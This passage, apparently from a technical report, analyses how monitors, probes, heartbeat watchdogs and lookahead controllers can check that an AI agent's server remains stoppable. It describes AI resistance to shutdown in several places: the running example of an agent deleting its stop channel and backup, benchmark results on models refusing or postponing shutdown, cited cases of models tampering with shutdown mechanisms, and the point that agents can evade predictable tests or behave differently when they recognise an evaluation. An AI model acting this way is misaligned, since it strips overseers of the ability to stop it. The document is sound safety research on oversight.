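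This method covers an extension of sHML, the fragment whose violations a single run can show. The extension adds φ ∨ ψ, provided that the box operators leading up to it contain only deterministic events. Achilleos and colleagues prove that every formula in the extended fragment has a monitor that is sound and violation-complete over many runs. They also prove maximality, meaning that every formula with such a monitor is equivalent to one in the extended fragment. Completeness and maximality assume that all internal events, which the monitor records but the requirement does not mention, are deterministic. Soundness does not need this assumption, so a tool can drop it and at worst miss some violations.

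The number of runs needed to refute a requirement has a lower bound but no general upper bound. When the alternatives joined by ∨ begin with different events, each needs a separate trace to refute it, so [receive]([service]ff ∨ [allocate]ff) needs at least two traces. For φ ∧ ψ, the lower bound is the smaller of the bounds for the two parts, because refuting either part is enough. Some systems need more traces than the lower bound. Achilleos and colleagues consider the requirement that a server able to allocate memory cannot close, and that this holds again after every serviced query. Two traces refute it for some servers, while others need three, four or more. These figures assume that every run is informative. The monitor is passive, so if the agent removes the channel after one edit in ten thousand, the team may wait a long time for the second trace.

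All runs must also start in the same state, which takes care on a server whose permissions survive a restart. If the agent removed the stop channel on Monday and nobody restored it, Tuesday's run starts in s2, and combining the two days' traces proves nothing about s0. Before each run, the team would have to reset the server from a snapshot and also reset any notes the agent keeps between sessions.

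### Why no number of runs refutes a possibility

AG EF off uses two operators that even the extended fragment lacks, ⟨α⟩ and min. Achilleos and colleagues show why the fragment cannot include ⟨α⟩. Suppose a monitor is sound and violation-complete for ⟨α⟩tt, which means "action α is possible". Take a system p that cannot do α. Because the monitor is violation-complete, it rejects some finite history that p can produce. Add one step to p, an α from its starting state, after which nothing more happens. The new system can still produce the same history, so the monitor rejects the new system even though α is now possible. The monitor is therefore not sound. The argument holds for a history of any size. Marking α as deterministic does not help either, because p had no α step for the new one to conflict with.

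A log of ten thousand runs in which no stop ever took effect could come from a server that cannot be stopped, or from one with a working stop channel that nobody used. More generally, adding a stop step to every running state that lacks one, as in the single-run proof, gives a system that satisfies AG EF off and can still produce the whole log.

A history cannot confirm AG EF off either, because we can build a system that produces every recorded trace and still violates the requirement. We unroll the original system along all the recorded traces at once and make work lead into a trap from the end of a longest trace. If every longest trace ends in stop, we make work lead into the trap from the state just before that stop instead. No recorded run can have continued with work from there, because it would be a longest trace that doesn't end in stop.

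*A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification* (Achilleos and Kyriakou, 2026) gives the general rule behind such arguments. Finite observations of a given kind can confirm a property if and only if every system with the property can show at least one observation that no system without it can show. The properties that can be confirmed are the open sets of the topology that the observations generate. When the observations are finite sets of traces, adding steps to a system never removes an observation it could already show, but it can turn a system that satisfies AG EF off into one that violates it, or the reverse. Finite sets of traces can therefore confirm neither AG EF off nor its negation.

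Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider, in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, find the same obstacle in requirements on sets of traces. One of their examples requires that for every run there is another run in which some signal has the opposite value at every step. One can make this requirement fail for any finite collection of finite traces by padding them to equal length and then adding the same state to each, so that no trace is the opposite of another. Adding every other conceivable execution instead gives each run its opposite, so the requirement holds. The collection alone therefore cannot settle whether the requirement holds. In a deterministic system, AG EF off has the same form, since every trace that has not yet stopped must have a continuation that ends in a stop. Bonakdarpour and colleagues propose using a model of the system to limit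 which further traces count as possible.

Earlier runs help answer the operator's more modest question, whether the server can be stopped now. Suppose the operator once stopped the server after "edit, undo", both events are deterministic, and the current run has so far produced "edit, undo". The server is then in a state equivalent to the one where the stop worked, so a stop would work now. A monitor with a single run could confirm this only by seeing the server stop. Earlier runs still cannot show that the server can't be stopped now, by the argument about ⟨α⟩tt.

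### When one event leads to different states

Without determinism, even the complete set of a system's traces may not settle whether AG EF off holds, because traces do not record which state an event led to. The systems P and Q are an example. If the event a is known to be deterministic, Q is ruled out.

Recording more detail can serve the same purpose. If one of two scripts carries out the configuration update in Q and the log records which one, the two outcomes no longer look alike. The analysis by Achilleos and colleagues also uses internal events to distinguish runs. For example, if two runs differ in an internal event before receive, the analysis does not combine them to refute the requirement about servicing and allocating.

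Which events should be marked deterministic depends on how the system is built. Achilleos and colleagues study this question for actor systems, in which concurrent processes communicate only by sending messages. In these systems, messages sent to and received from known addresses are deterministic events, but communication over private addresses is not. If two messages are on their way to a private process, the log shows the same anonymous event whichever arrives first, although the process may behave differently afterwards. On the server, an event that contains the full text of a change is a better candidate than one called only "edit", since edits to different files would share that name.

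Now suppose that the system is deterministic and has at most n states, including off. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so every reachable running state can be reached in at most n − 2 steps. If off can be reached from there, it takes at most n − 1 further steps. The complete set of traces of length up to 2n − 3 is therefore enough to determine whether AG EF off holds. For the server, n is 5, so the maximum length is 7. The set includes the trace "edit, remove, purge" but no trace that continues it to a stop, so the server violates the requirement.

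Both assumptions are necessary. P has three states and Q has four, so a bound on the number of states does not by itself distinguish them. If the system is deterministic but has no such bound, a trap or a working stop could lie just beyond the longest trace examined.

Conformance testing, in which engineers send inputs to a black box to check it against a specification, commonly makes the same two assumptions. It also assumes that the tester can reset the system and try any input in any state. Under these conditions a finite set of tests can be complete, but the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of states the black box may have beyond those in the specification. For example, a server might work like a combination lock, losing its stop channel only after one particular sequence of n − 2 events and returning to its starting state after any wrong event. With six events to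 choose from besides stop, a tester has to cover 216 sequences when n is 5 and about a hundred trillion when n is 20. For an AI agent, bounding the number of states is the larger problem, because the text that the language model has read so far is part of the state.

The complete set of traces also contains more information than a log. The absence of a trace in which a stop follows "edit, remove, purge" is evidence only if someone has established that the stop was impossible, not just untried.

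### Events that report what a state allows

In *A Framework for Parameterized Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues let a trace also record facts, called conditions, about the states it passes through. For a chosen set of conditions, the software that connects the monitor to the system reports which ones hold in the current state, and the monitor can react to a report as it would to an event. They prove that the requirements whose violations such a monitor can detect are those expressible in sHML extended with formulas of the form ¬c ∨ φ, meaning "if condition c holds, then φ must hold". This fragment, too, is maximal for the chosen conditions.

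One useful condition to report is that the system cannot perform a certain action. Such reports arise naturally when the system refuses a requested action. Aceto and colleagues describe a server that should not promise a client a resource it cannot allocate. A single trace refutes this requirement if it contains the client's request, a report that allocation is impossible, and then the promise.

The requirement that stop is enabled in every running state can be written as

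max X. (⟨stop⟩tt ∧ [W]X)

where W again stands for all events except stop. A monitor that sees only events cannot detect its violations. Now let the server report in each state whether stop is enabled. The subformula ⟨stop⟩tt is equivalent to ⟨stop⟩tt ∨ ff, or "if stop is not enabled, then false", which has the form the theorem allows. "Always enabled" has become an ordinary safety property. On the server, the monitor reads edit and remove, receives the report that stop is not enabled, and rejects. It needs only one run and no assumption about determinism, because the report describes the state that this run has actually reached.

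A false report of "enabled" hides a violation, while a false report of "not enabled" causes a false alarm. The report should therefore come from a component that the agent cannot change. That component has to check whether stop commands can get through, because a configuration file can list the stop channel while a firewall rule blocks every command sent over it.

A report of "enabled" can also be out of date before anyone reads it, because a server may be able to drop its stop channel through a silent step, an internal step that produces no event. Aceto and colleagues use a process like this to show that "α is possible" differs from "α is possible after any number of silent steps". Conversely, a server in the middle of a restart may refuse a stop that it would accept a second later. When silent steps are present, Aceto and colleagues therefore count a refusal only if the system is stable,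 meaning that no silent step is pending.

The other drawback is that the monitor checks a stricter requirement than AG EF off. It rejects as soon as the agent removes the channel, even on the server without purge, which satisfies AG EF off. This rejection is correct on the operator reading, but on the cooperative reading it is a false alarm about AG EF off, even though it correctly reports a violation of the stricter requirement.

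### Traces that name their states

A server could also report which state it is in. Any run that ends in a stop then shows that every state visited in that run can reach off. For example, if a past run went from s0 to s1, back to s0, and then stopped, a monitor that sees the server enter s1 today can immediately report that stopping is possible. This holds however the server reached s1 and whether or not the events were deterministic.

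Aceto and colleagues consider the case where records link earlier traces to particular states. With an unlimited number of earlier runs, a monitor can detect violations of exactly those requirements that can be written in sHML with φ ∨ ψ allowed anywhere. The restriction to deterministic events is no longer needed because the records show whether two traces passed through the same state.

The operators ⟨α⟩ and min are still missing. The combined logs contain only the states and steps seen so far, so a step absent from them may be possible but not yet taken. For example, a thousand visits to s3, each followed by work, do not show that s3 has no restore step.

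### The tree of futures to a fixed depth

A report that stop is enabled covers only the next step. The framework of Aceto and colleagues also allows reports that cover more steps, such as one describing everything the system could do within the next k steps. They suggest obtaining these by analysing components in advance and attaching the results to the program as annotations. If k is small, checking at runtime may take little enough computation to be practical.

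Let E₁ be ⟨stop⟩tt, and let Eₖ₊₁ be ⟨stop⟩tt ∨ ⟨W⟩Eₖ. Then Eₖ means that stopping is possible within k steps, and the requirement that this is always so in a running state is

max X. (Eₖ ∧ [W]X)

For k = 1, the requirement is that stop is always enabled. If reports are truthful to depth k, a single trace can refute the requirement for any k. On the server, E₁ holds in s0 and s1, and E₂ also holds in s2, where the agent can restore the channel and the operator can then stop the server. A monitor with k = 2 therefore accepts maintenance that takes one step to undo, but rejects when the agent purges the backup. A larger k permits longer repairs. The agent may take the repair steps, so for k above 1 the requirement is a bounded form of the cooperative reading.

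For the server, rejecting at s3 happens to be right about AG EF off as well, but the reports alone do not justify that conclusion. A different server could have, in place of s3, a row of k + 1 states in which each work event moves it one state along and only the last state accepts a stop. From the first state in the row, the next k steps look exactly as they do from s3, yet this server can still be stopped. However large k is, the tree to depth k therefore refutes "stopping is possible within k steps" but does not settle whether EF off holds. A state other than off with no steps at all would be an exception, but a server that can go on working has no such state. A tree to depth k also cannot confirm AG EF off for a system that may still be running after k steps, because a trap may lie just below the last level.

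Achilleos and Kyriakou compare several kinds of finite tree. A tree of steps that a system can perform distinguishes more than traces do. Suppose that in one system, action a leads either to a state that allows only b or to one that allows only c, while in another system, a leads to a state that allows both. The two systems have the same traces, but only the second can match the tree "a, then a choice of b and c". Such a tree cannot show that a step is missing. Comparing two systems in both directions to a bounded depth can, and Achilleos and Kyriakou show that observations of this kind can confirm that a system can do nothing at all. The refutation of Eₖ needs this stronger kind of observation because it depends on the tree containing no stop.

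An observer can settle the unbounded property by recognising states that have occurred before. The only step from s3 is work, and if the observer can tell that work leads back to s3, it does not need to look further down the tree. In general, if a set of states does not include off and no step leads out of the set, stopping is impossible from every state in it. An observer that starts from s0 and expands each state only when it first appears finds s1 and off after one step, s2 after two and s3 after three. The fourth level adds only the step from s3 back to itself. The observer then has all five states and ten steps, and can compute AG EF off exactly.

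A known bound of n states is enough even if the observer cannot recognise repeated states, because Eₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to EF off. This still holds if the system is nondeterministic, because the observer sees the tree and not just the traces.

Recognising a repeated state is harder on a real server than in the example. A server that appends every event to a log never returns to exactly the same state, and neither does an agent that remembers its past actions. Someone has to decide which differences can be ignored because they cannot affect future steps. Justifying that decision requires knowing how the system works, which its traces do not show.

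## Testing the stop channel: probes, heartbeats and drills

The monitors described so far only observe, so they provide no evidence about a stop channel that nobody uses. An operator can get evidence by sending test messages that require only a reply. A monitor can observe whether each test message gets a reply, though not whether the channel could have carried a message that nobody sent.

Suppose the requirement is that every test message gets an answer within d seconds. The deadline makes this a safety property, which one trace can refute. On the example server, tests get answers in s0 and s1 but not in s2 or s3, where the channel is gone. The monitor has to record tests where the operator sends them, because a test sent in s2 never appears in the server's log. We also need a second requirement, that at most T hours pass between tests, because an execution with no tests satisfies the first.

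An answered test shows that the test message reached the server, which a report that stop is enabled does not show. It does not by itself prove that a stop would work, because a black-box server might answer every test even in a trap state, where it can no longer be stopped. The more of the path the test and stop messages share, the stronger the evidence that a stop would work.

On the server, the operator's console signs a stop command and sends it over the network to a receiver, a small program that runs separately from the agent. The receiver checks the signature, then tries to end the agent's process, which it has permission to do. The stop succeeds only if the process ends and nothing restarts it.

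### A probe that leaves the agent running

A probe follows the path of a stop command but turns back before the last step:

1. The console signs a test message containing a fresh random number and sends it to the address that receives stop commands.
2. The receiver checks the signature and whether it may end the agent's process. On Unix-like systems it can do this with "signal 0", which runs the permission check without affecting the process.
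3. The receiver signs the number and sends it back, and the monitor checks the number and the time.

Each probe carries a fresh number so that a recorded answer to an earlier probe can't pass for a new one. The stop channel's receiver has to write the answer itself, because an answer from the agent would show only that the agent answers messages.

A probe tests the console, the network, the receiver and the receiver's permission to signal the process. The team still has to assume that the process will end when the receiver sends the real signal, and that it will stay ended. For example, a process stuck waiting for a disk can pass the permission check but take a long time to end. Probes barely disturb the server, so a team can send one every minute.

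### A heartbeat that keeps the agent running

An unanswered probe tells the operator that the channel is broken, but by then the operator may have no other way to stop the server. With a heartbeat and a watchdog, silence itself triggers the stop:

1. The operator's side sends a signed "continue" message every 10 seconds.
2. The watchdog, a timer outside the agent's control, restarts a 35-second countdown whenever a valid message arrives.
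3. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog cuts the agent's power.

To stop the server, the operator stops sending. No command has to get through.

This adds a step timeout → off to each of states s2 and s3. The agent cannot block that step, so s3 is no longer a trap. The operator can move the system to off from every state by staying silent, and the requirement holds even on the operator reading. This assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the watchdog or forge heartbeats. The signing key must therefore stay off the server, and each message needs a fresh number so that the agent cannot replay an old one.

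Heartbeats test the sender, the network and the watchdog's receiver. If one of these links goes silent, the server stops, which is inconvenient but safe. The dangerous failures are a timer that never runs out and a power switch that sticks, and ordinary heartbeats test neither. The team has to withhold the heartbeats occasionally to see whether the server shuts off. The heartbeat design assumes that the operator can silence the sender, which is not certain if the sender is an automatic script on another machine.

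With these settings, three lost messages in a row cause an unwanted stop of the server. If the network loses each message independently with probability 1%, this happens about once every four months. It happens more often if losses come in bursts. A longer countdown makes unwanted stops rarer but gives the agent more time to act after the operator falls silent.

### A full shutdown drill

In a drill, the operator sends the real stop command during normal work. The team then checks from outside the server that the agent's process has ended, that its network traffic has stopped and that nothing restarts it. Afterwards the team restores the server and sends a probe to confirm that the channel works again. Restoring the server begins a new execution.

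A drill exercises every link in the stop channel, and a successful one proves that the server could be turned off from the state it was in. The team has to assume that the result holds for other states and times. A drill on a quiet Sunday does not show that the receiver responds when the agent is using all of the server's processing power. It also does not cover jobs that the agent has started on other machines. Drills interrupt work, so a team will run far fewer of them than probes.

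### How often to test

Like a stop channel, an emergency valve in a chemical plant can sit idle for months with a fault that stays hidden until a test or an emergency reveals it. Engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the valve does not work when needed. They estimate it with methods from IEC 61508, a family of international standards for electronic safety systems.

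Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual estimate for a single channel. Let r be the rate of undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. The probability that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−rt), which is about rt as long as rt is small. Its average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ rt dt = rT/2

With r = 0.000001 per hour, on average about 44 in 10,000 stop attempts would fail with yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) and about 4 in 10,000 with monthly tests (every 730 hours). Just before a test, the risk is twice the average.

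Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret the figure as the average share of time the channel is down, which is about 38 hours a year with yearly tests. In most years the channel is never down, but when a yearly test finds it down, it has been down for six months on average.

The estimate assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate, that every test reveals every failure, and that repair is quick and leaves the channel as good as new. According to HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, an appendix from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the estimate applies only if real demands are rare, at most one a year and two per test interval. An operator who stops the agent every day would usually discover a failure during a real stop, before the next monthly test.

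Slow repairs add to the risk. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives a fuller formula, which multiplies the rate of dangerous failures by the channel's mean down time, including repair. Lundteigen and Rausand give the extra risk as r times the mean repair time, so a two-week repair would add 0.00034, almost doubling the figure for monthly tests. Repair adds no risk if the plant stays in a safe state until it is finished, which for the server means keeping the agent off until its stop channel works again.

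A plant can estimate r from the failure records of many similar devices, but a team that built its own stop channel has no such records, and passed tests provide little information about r. If r were 0.000001 per hour, about 114 yearly tests would pass on average before one failed. Passing twelve monthly tests rules out only rates above 0.00034 per hour, at 95% confidence. At that rate, more than one stop attempt in ten would fail.

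### Failures that the estimate leaves out

Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, say that assuming tests reveal every failure is too optimistic for many applications, because provoking a real upset to test the response is often infeasible or dangerous. HSE gives an illustrative example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant tests it only at a full shutdown every four years, its average probability of failure is 0.032. Also moving the valve partway every three months catches faults that account for 0.009 of the yearly rate, which lowers the probability to 0.015. Moving it every hour would barely lower the probability further, because faults that only a full test can find contribute 0.014.

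Probes and drills are related in the same way. If half of r came from faults that only a drill reveals, a team that sent a probe every minute and held a drill once a year would still have a failure probability of 0.0022.

The formula fits software faults badly because software does not wear out. A stop handler that fails whenever the disk is full has had that fault from the start. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore models software with a constant probability of failure on each demand. Testing more often lowers this probability only if a test exposes the fault and someone fixes it.

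A probe can also succeed when a real stop command would fail, because the two may take different paths. A firewall may let probes through and block stop commands, or a separate health-check program may answer the probes. To reduce this risk, the team can send both in the same message format and mark which is which in a field that only the receiver's last step reads.

The agent's actions between tests are not random failures. If edit, remove and purge take the agent less than a minute, an hourly probe may find the server already in s3, even though the server answered every earlier test. To be sure of catching it in s2, while the agent can still restore the channel, the team needs to test at intervals shorter than the time between remove and purge. An agent that can predict the tests could remove the channel after each one and restore it before the next, passing every test although the channel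 is missing most of the time. Testing at independent random times makes this much harder. If the channel is missing a tenth of the time, the agent has about a 4% chance of passing thirty such tests.

### When the agent has to comply

In some systems the stop request reaches the agent as text, and the stop channel works only if the agent acts on it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether it does. The method takes a recorded trajectory, which contains the messages, commands and results of an agent working on a task, cuts it off at a chosen point, and inserts a shutdown request. The model under test then responds. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first have the test software check the request's signature. If it issues another task command instead, the software blocks the command and counts the response as non-compliant.

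Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, using six versions of the request and ten positions, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The sources were SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs; Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

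These rates leave out replies that contain neither a decision nor a task command, but an operator who gets such a reply has not stopped the agent either. The table shows all outcomes on Terminal-Bench 2 as percentages. The last column comes from a smaller experiment in which the request was plain text that the model could not verify.

| Model | Stopped | Non-compliant | No decision | Stopped, no signature check available |
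|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 93.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 77.0 |

Six of the seven models stopped less often when they could not check the signature. DeepSeek stopped more often, perhaps because the signature check made the reply format harder to follow. Models that stop readily without a check are also easier for an intruder to stop. When Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in data that the agents read during a task, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never.

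Agents sometimes failed to comply even after the software had confirmed a request's signature. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget, the amount of text it may process, as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

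Non-compliance also depended on the position of the request. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, whereas Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A test at a single point would miss such changes.

ShutdownMod tests only the agent's decision whether to accept a shutdown. It replays recordings, so a reply that accepts the shutdown does not show that a running process would end. An agent that manipulates its operator into never sending a request would also get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

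### Tests that the agent recognises

A watchdog that cuts the power works the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test, but if stopping depends on the agent's compliance, the agent may behave differently when it suspects one. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A model can recognise a test without changing what it does, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about the size or direction of the effect.

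Evidence from other models is mixed on how testing affects behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured agent behaviour. peralice calls this result very tentative.

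A model's pass rate in shutdown tests is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would stop in real use. It may still help a team choose between models. OpenAI reports that models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use.

Biyani and colleagues used the developer sessions partly to make their tests harder to recognise. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Transcripts from the two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98 with the shutdown request included. Developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, so the shutdown exchange makes a session look much more like a test. Still, 0.79 is close to the 0.81 average that the same judges gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. These scores do not measure what the tested agents themselves believed.

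Stops that the operator orders for ordinary reasons avoid the problem because they are not tests. Recording how long each one took and what the agent did after the request gives the team direct evidence about real use, though probably from far fewer cases.

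## Predicting from a model whether stopping is still possible

A server can answer every probe of its stop channel and still be three steps from a state in which nobody can stop it. Probes of the current state do not reveal this, but a model can. A predictive monitor combines the observed trace with a model to judge possible futures. Suppose its model is the server's complete and correct transition table, and it always knows the current state. Hidden states and wrong models raise further problems.

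The table shows that the server violates AG EF off. At runtime, the monitor still has to determine whether the current execution has left the recoverable set and, if not, how close it is to leaving.

### Working backwards from off

The same rounds that evaluate the formula for reaching off also compute the recoverable set. They start with {off}, and each round adds every state that has a step into the set. The first round gives {off, s0, s1}, the second gives {off, s0, s1, s2}, and the third adds nothing.

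A state's distance to off is the smallest number of steps that can take the server from that state to off, and it equals the number of the round in which the state joins the set. State s3 never joins, so its distance is infinite. The table follows the trace "edit, remove, purge". Its last column gives the smallest number of steps that can take the server out of the recoverable set.

| Last event | State | Can still reach off | Distance to off | Steps to possible loss |
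|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | s0 | yes | 1 | 3 |
| edit | s1 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| remove | s2 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| purge | s3 | no | infinite | 0 |

A yes-or-no monitor raises its alarm only after purge, when it is too late. The distance rises from 1 to 2 one step earlier, while the agent can still restore the channel.

The distance does not always give such a warning, because one step can lower it by at most 1 but can raise it by any amount. If s1 had a step that deleted the channel and the backup together, the distance would jump from 1 to infinite. The number of steps to possible loss is more dependable. No single step can lower it by more than 1, so it always reaches 1 before it reaches 0. A second backward search, starting from the states outside the recoverable set, computes it. This measure can raise false alarms, because a value of 1 means only that the next step could take the system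 outside the recoverable set, and the agent may not intend to take that step.

Both searches take little computing time for a model that fits in memory. If the program stores the incoming steps of each state, it needs to examine each state and each step only once, so the time grows in proportion to their number. A team can run the searches before deployment, and the monitor then needs one table lookup per event. The difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies when components combine, so forty independent on/off settings give about a trillion states.

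On the operator reading, the agent may refuse to help, so the backward step has to change. A state now joins the set in either of two cases:

- The operator has a step from it into the set.
- The agent has at least one step from it, and all the agent's steps lead into the set.

The first case assumes that a stop takes effect at once, and the second assumes that the agent eventually takes a step if the operator waits. The computation starts again from {off}. The first round adds s0 and s1, and the second adds nothing, because the agent need not choose restore in s2. The computation still takes time proportional to the size of the model if the program counts, for each state, the agent's steps that do not yet lead into the set.

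The distance along the same trace is now 1, 1, infinite, infinite, so it gives no warning before the loss. The number of steps to possible loss is 2, 1, 0, 0, which does give a warning in s1. But the agent enters s1 every time it edits permissions, so an operator who stopped the server at each warning would stop it at every edit.

A monitor can also use these numbers to recommend actions. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes a program that runs alongside a system. After each event, it computes the best value the execution can still achieve and recommends a next action that keeps that value achievable. If the system takes a different action, the program recalculates from the resulting state.

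For a server that someone wants to stop, let the value of an execution be minus the number of steps it takes to reach off. After k steps, in a state at distance d from off, the best achievable value is −(k + d). Along "edit, remove, purge", this value goes from −1 to −2, −4 and then −∞. Fisman and Sudit point out that the best achievable value can never rise during a run. The distance, however, can fall again, as it does when the agent restores the channel. In s2 the recommendation is restore. For most of the value functions Fisman and Sudit study, each recommendation takes constant time once the preparatory computation is done. The program only makes recommendations, and on this server the one in s2 helps only if the agent follows it.

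### Proving in advance that a way to stop always exists

The backward search needs finitely many states. Lamport gives a proof method that also works for infinitely many. To prove that P is always possible, one looks for a rescue plan, a rule M that picks out some of the steps the system may take. The proof then has two parts:

1. Any execution that at some point switches to the plan, and from then on keeps taking M steps as long as there are any, makes P true again and again.
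2. Every finite beginning of an execution can be continued in such a way.

Together they show that P is possible at every point, because the system could switch to the plan there. The second part usually needs no separate argument, because Lamport proves that it holds whenever M contains only steps the system allows and the proof assumes fairness only for steps in M. This fairness assumption is used only in the proof and isn't a claim about the system, so the result holds even if the system never follows the plan.

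Lamport illustrates the method with a system of two integers, x and y, that both start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may instead raise or lower y by 1. The plan for showing that y can always become 17 is to move x to 0 and then y to 17. From x = 3 and y = 20, for example, this takes six steps. A backward search from y = 17 would never end, because every round adds new pairs of numbers.

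For the server without purge, the plan is "stop in s0 and s1, restore in s2". It reaches the off state in at most two steps from any running state, so stopping is always possible. If the table includes purge, the first part of the proof fails, because an execution may already have entered s3 before it switches to the plan. The plan uses restore, a step the agent takes, so the proof applies to the cooperative reading.

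Lamport also proves that the method is complete in a relative sense. If P is always possible, and one can prove all the necessary facts about single steps, then a suitable plan exists and one can prove that it works. The argument uses the same distances as the backward search. Let Pₙ be true in the states from which P can become true in n steps but no fewer. The plan is to take only steps that lead from a state where Pₙ₊₁ is true to a state where Pₙ is true. This works from every state at a finite distance, and if P is always possible, every reachable state is at a finite distance.

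### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

Some models are too large for a complete backward search, and some systems change while they run. For such cases, Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992), in *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, proposed computing only the next N steps. After each event, a program builds a new tree of everything the system could do within N steps and uses it to make its decision.

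Chung and colleagues designed the scheme for a supervisor, a program that decides which events to allow next, but a monitor can use the same tree to judge whether stopping is possible. A branch that reaches the off state is a way to stop. If the system is still running where a branch ends, the outcome is undecided, and they call the branch pending. A conservative program treats pending branches as ending badly, and an optimistic one treats them as ending well.

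From s2, a tree of depth 1 contains the branches work, restore and purge. None of them reaches off, so all three are pending. The conservative monitor wrongly reports that stopping is impossible, while the optimistic monitor correctly reports that it is possible, though no branch in the tree shows this. At depth 2 the tree contains "restore, stop", and both monitors correctly report that stopping is possible.

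From s3, every tree consists of a single pending branch of work events, so the conservative monitor is right at any depth and the optimistic monitor is wrong. The conservative monitor's mistakes about whether off is reachable are therefore false alarms, and they disappear once N is at least the largest finite distance to off, which is 2 on the server. The optimistic monitor misses real losses, and increasing N does not help here.

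A supervisor has a harder task, since some events are uncontrollable, meaning that it cannot prevent them. It must keep the system within its rules and make sure that the system can always still complete its task. If reaching off counts as completing the task, the second condition says that stopping stays possible. Moulton, Marasco and Rudie (2020), in *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, a tutorial on the scheme, compare both versions with the ideal supervisor, which someone computes in advance from the whole model and which forbids only what it must:

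- If an ideal supervisor exists, the conservative version never allows anything it would forbid. Looking further ahead never makes the conservative version stricter. If it finds a safe action at the start, it will find one after every later event.
- The optimistic version never forbids anything the ideal supervisor would allow, and looking further ahead never makes it more lenient. It may lead the system into a state where no safe action is left.

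For some systems, no N makes either version match the ideal supervisor. This can happen when uncontrollable events can follow one another without limit, so the outcome always lies beyond the edge of the tree. An agent produces such sequences if it can keep working forever and its operator cannot prevent this.

Moulton and colleagues work through an example in which a supervisor directs aircraft flying clockwise through the sections of airspace around an airfield. Two aircraft may never share a section, and an arriving aircraft may wait for at most one of the supervisor's actions. With five aircraft, the model has about 600,000 states. As first stated, the problem has no solution, because arrivals in quick succession can force two aircraft into one section. When limits are added on how closely aircraft may follow each other and how many may be present, the model has about ten million states,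 and an optimistic supervisor needs to look at least 29 steps ahead. In the longest dangerous sequence, which has 28 events, four aircraft take up positions that leave no room for a fifth.

At first, no N could be found for the conservative supervisor, because the task counted as complete only once the aircraft had gone, and another could always arrive before that. Moulton and colleagues suggest counting every safe state as complete. With that change, 33 steps are enough.

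Looking ahead does not always save work. A tree with three branches at every node has about 69 trillion nodes at depth 29, far more than the ten million states of the airfield model. A program can avoid much of this work by merging branches that reach the same state, or by reusing results from the previous tree. Moulton and colleagues describe a later method by Chung and colleagues that reuses results. Once the conservative version has found a state safe, it does not have to examine that state again in the next tree.

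### What to assume beyond the last step

Kumar, Cheung and Marcus, in *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems*, object to both treatments of pending branches. The conservative one forbids too much, and the optimistic one can let the system break the rules. They also consider the optimistic treatment badly defined, because applying it requires knowing whether an N-step branch can still be completed, which depends on steps beyond the tree. Some assumptions of the original scheme have the same flaw, such as the assumption that the uncontrolled system can always complete its task, which nobody can check by looking N steps ahead.

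Their alternative is to assume that any sequence of events may follow the last known step. The supervisor then computes what it can safely allow in this extended model. If the real system can do less than the extended model, the supervisor is merely stricter than necessary. Any further knowledge of the system can make the supervisor less strict. In a database, for example, some other event must occur between two crashes, so the supervisor can leave out all continuations with two crashes in a row.

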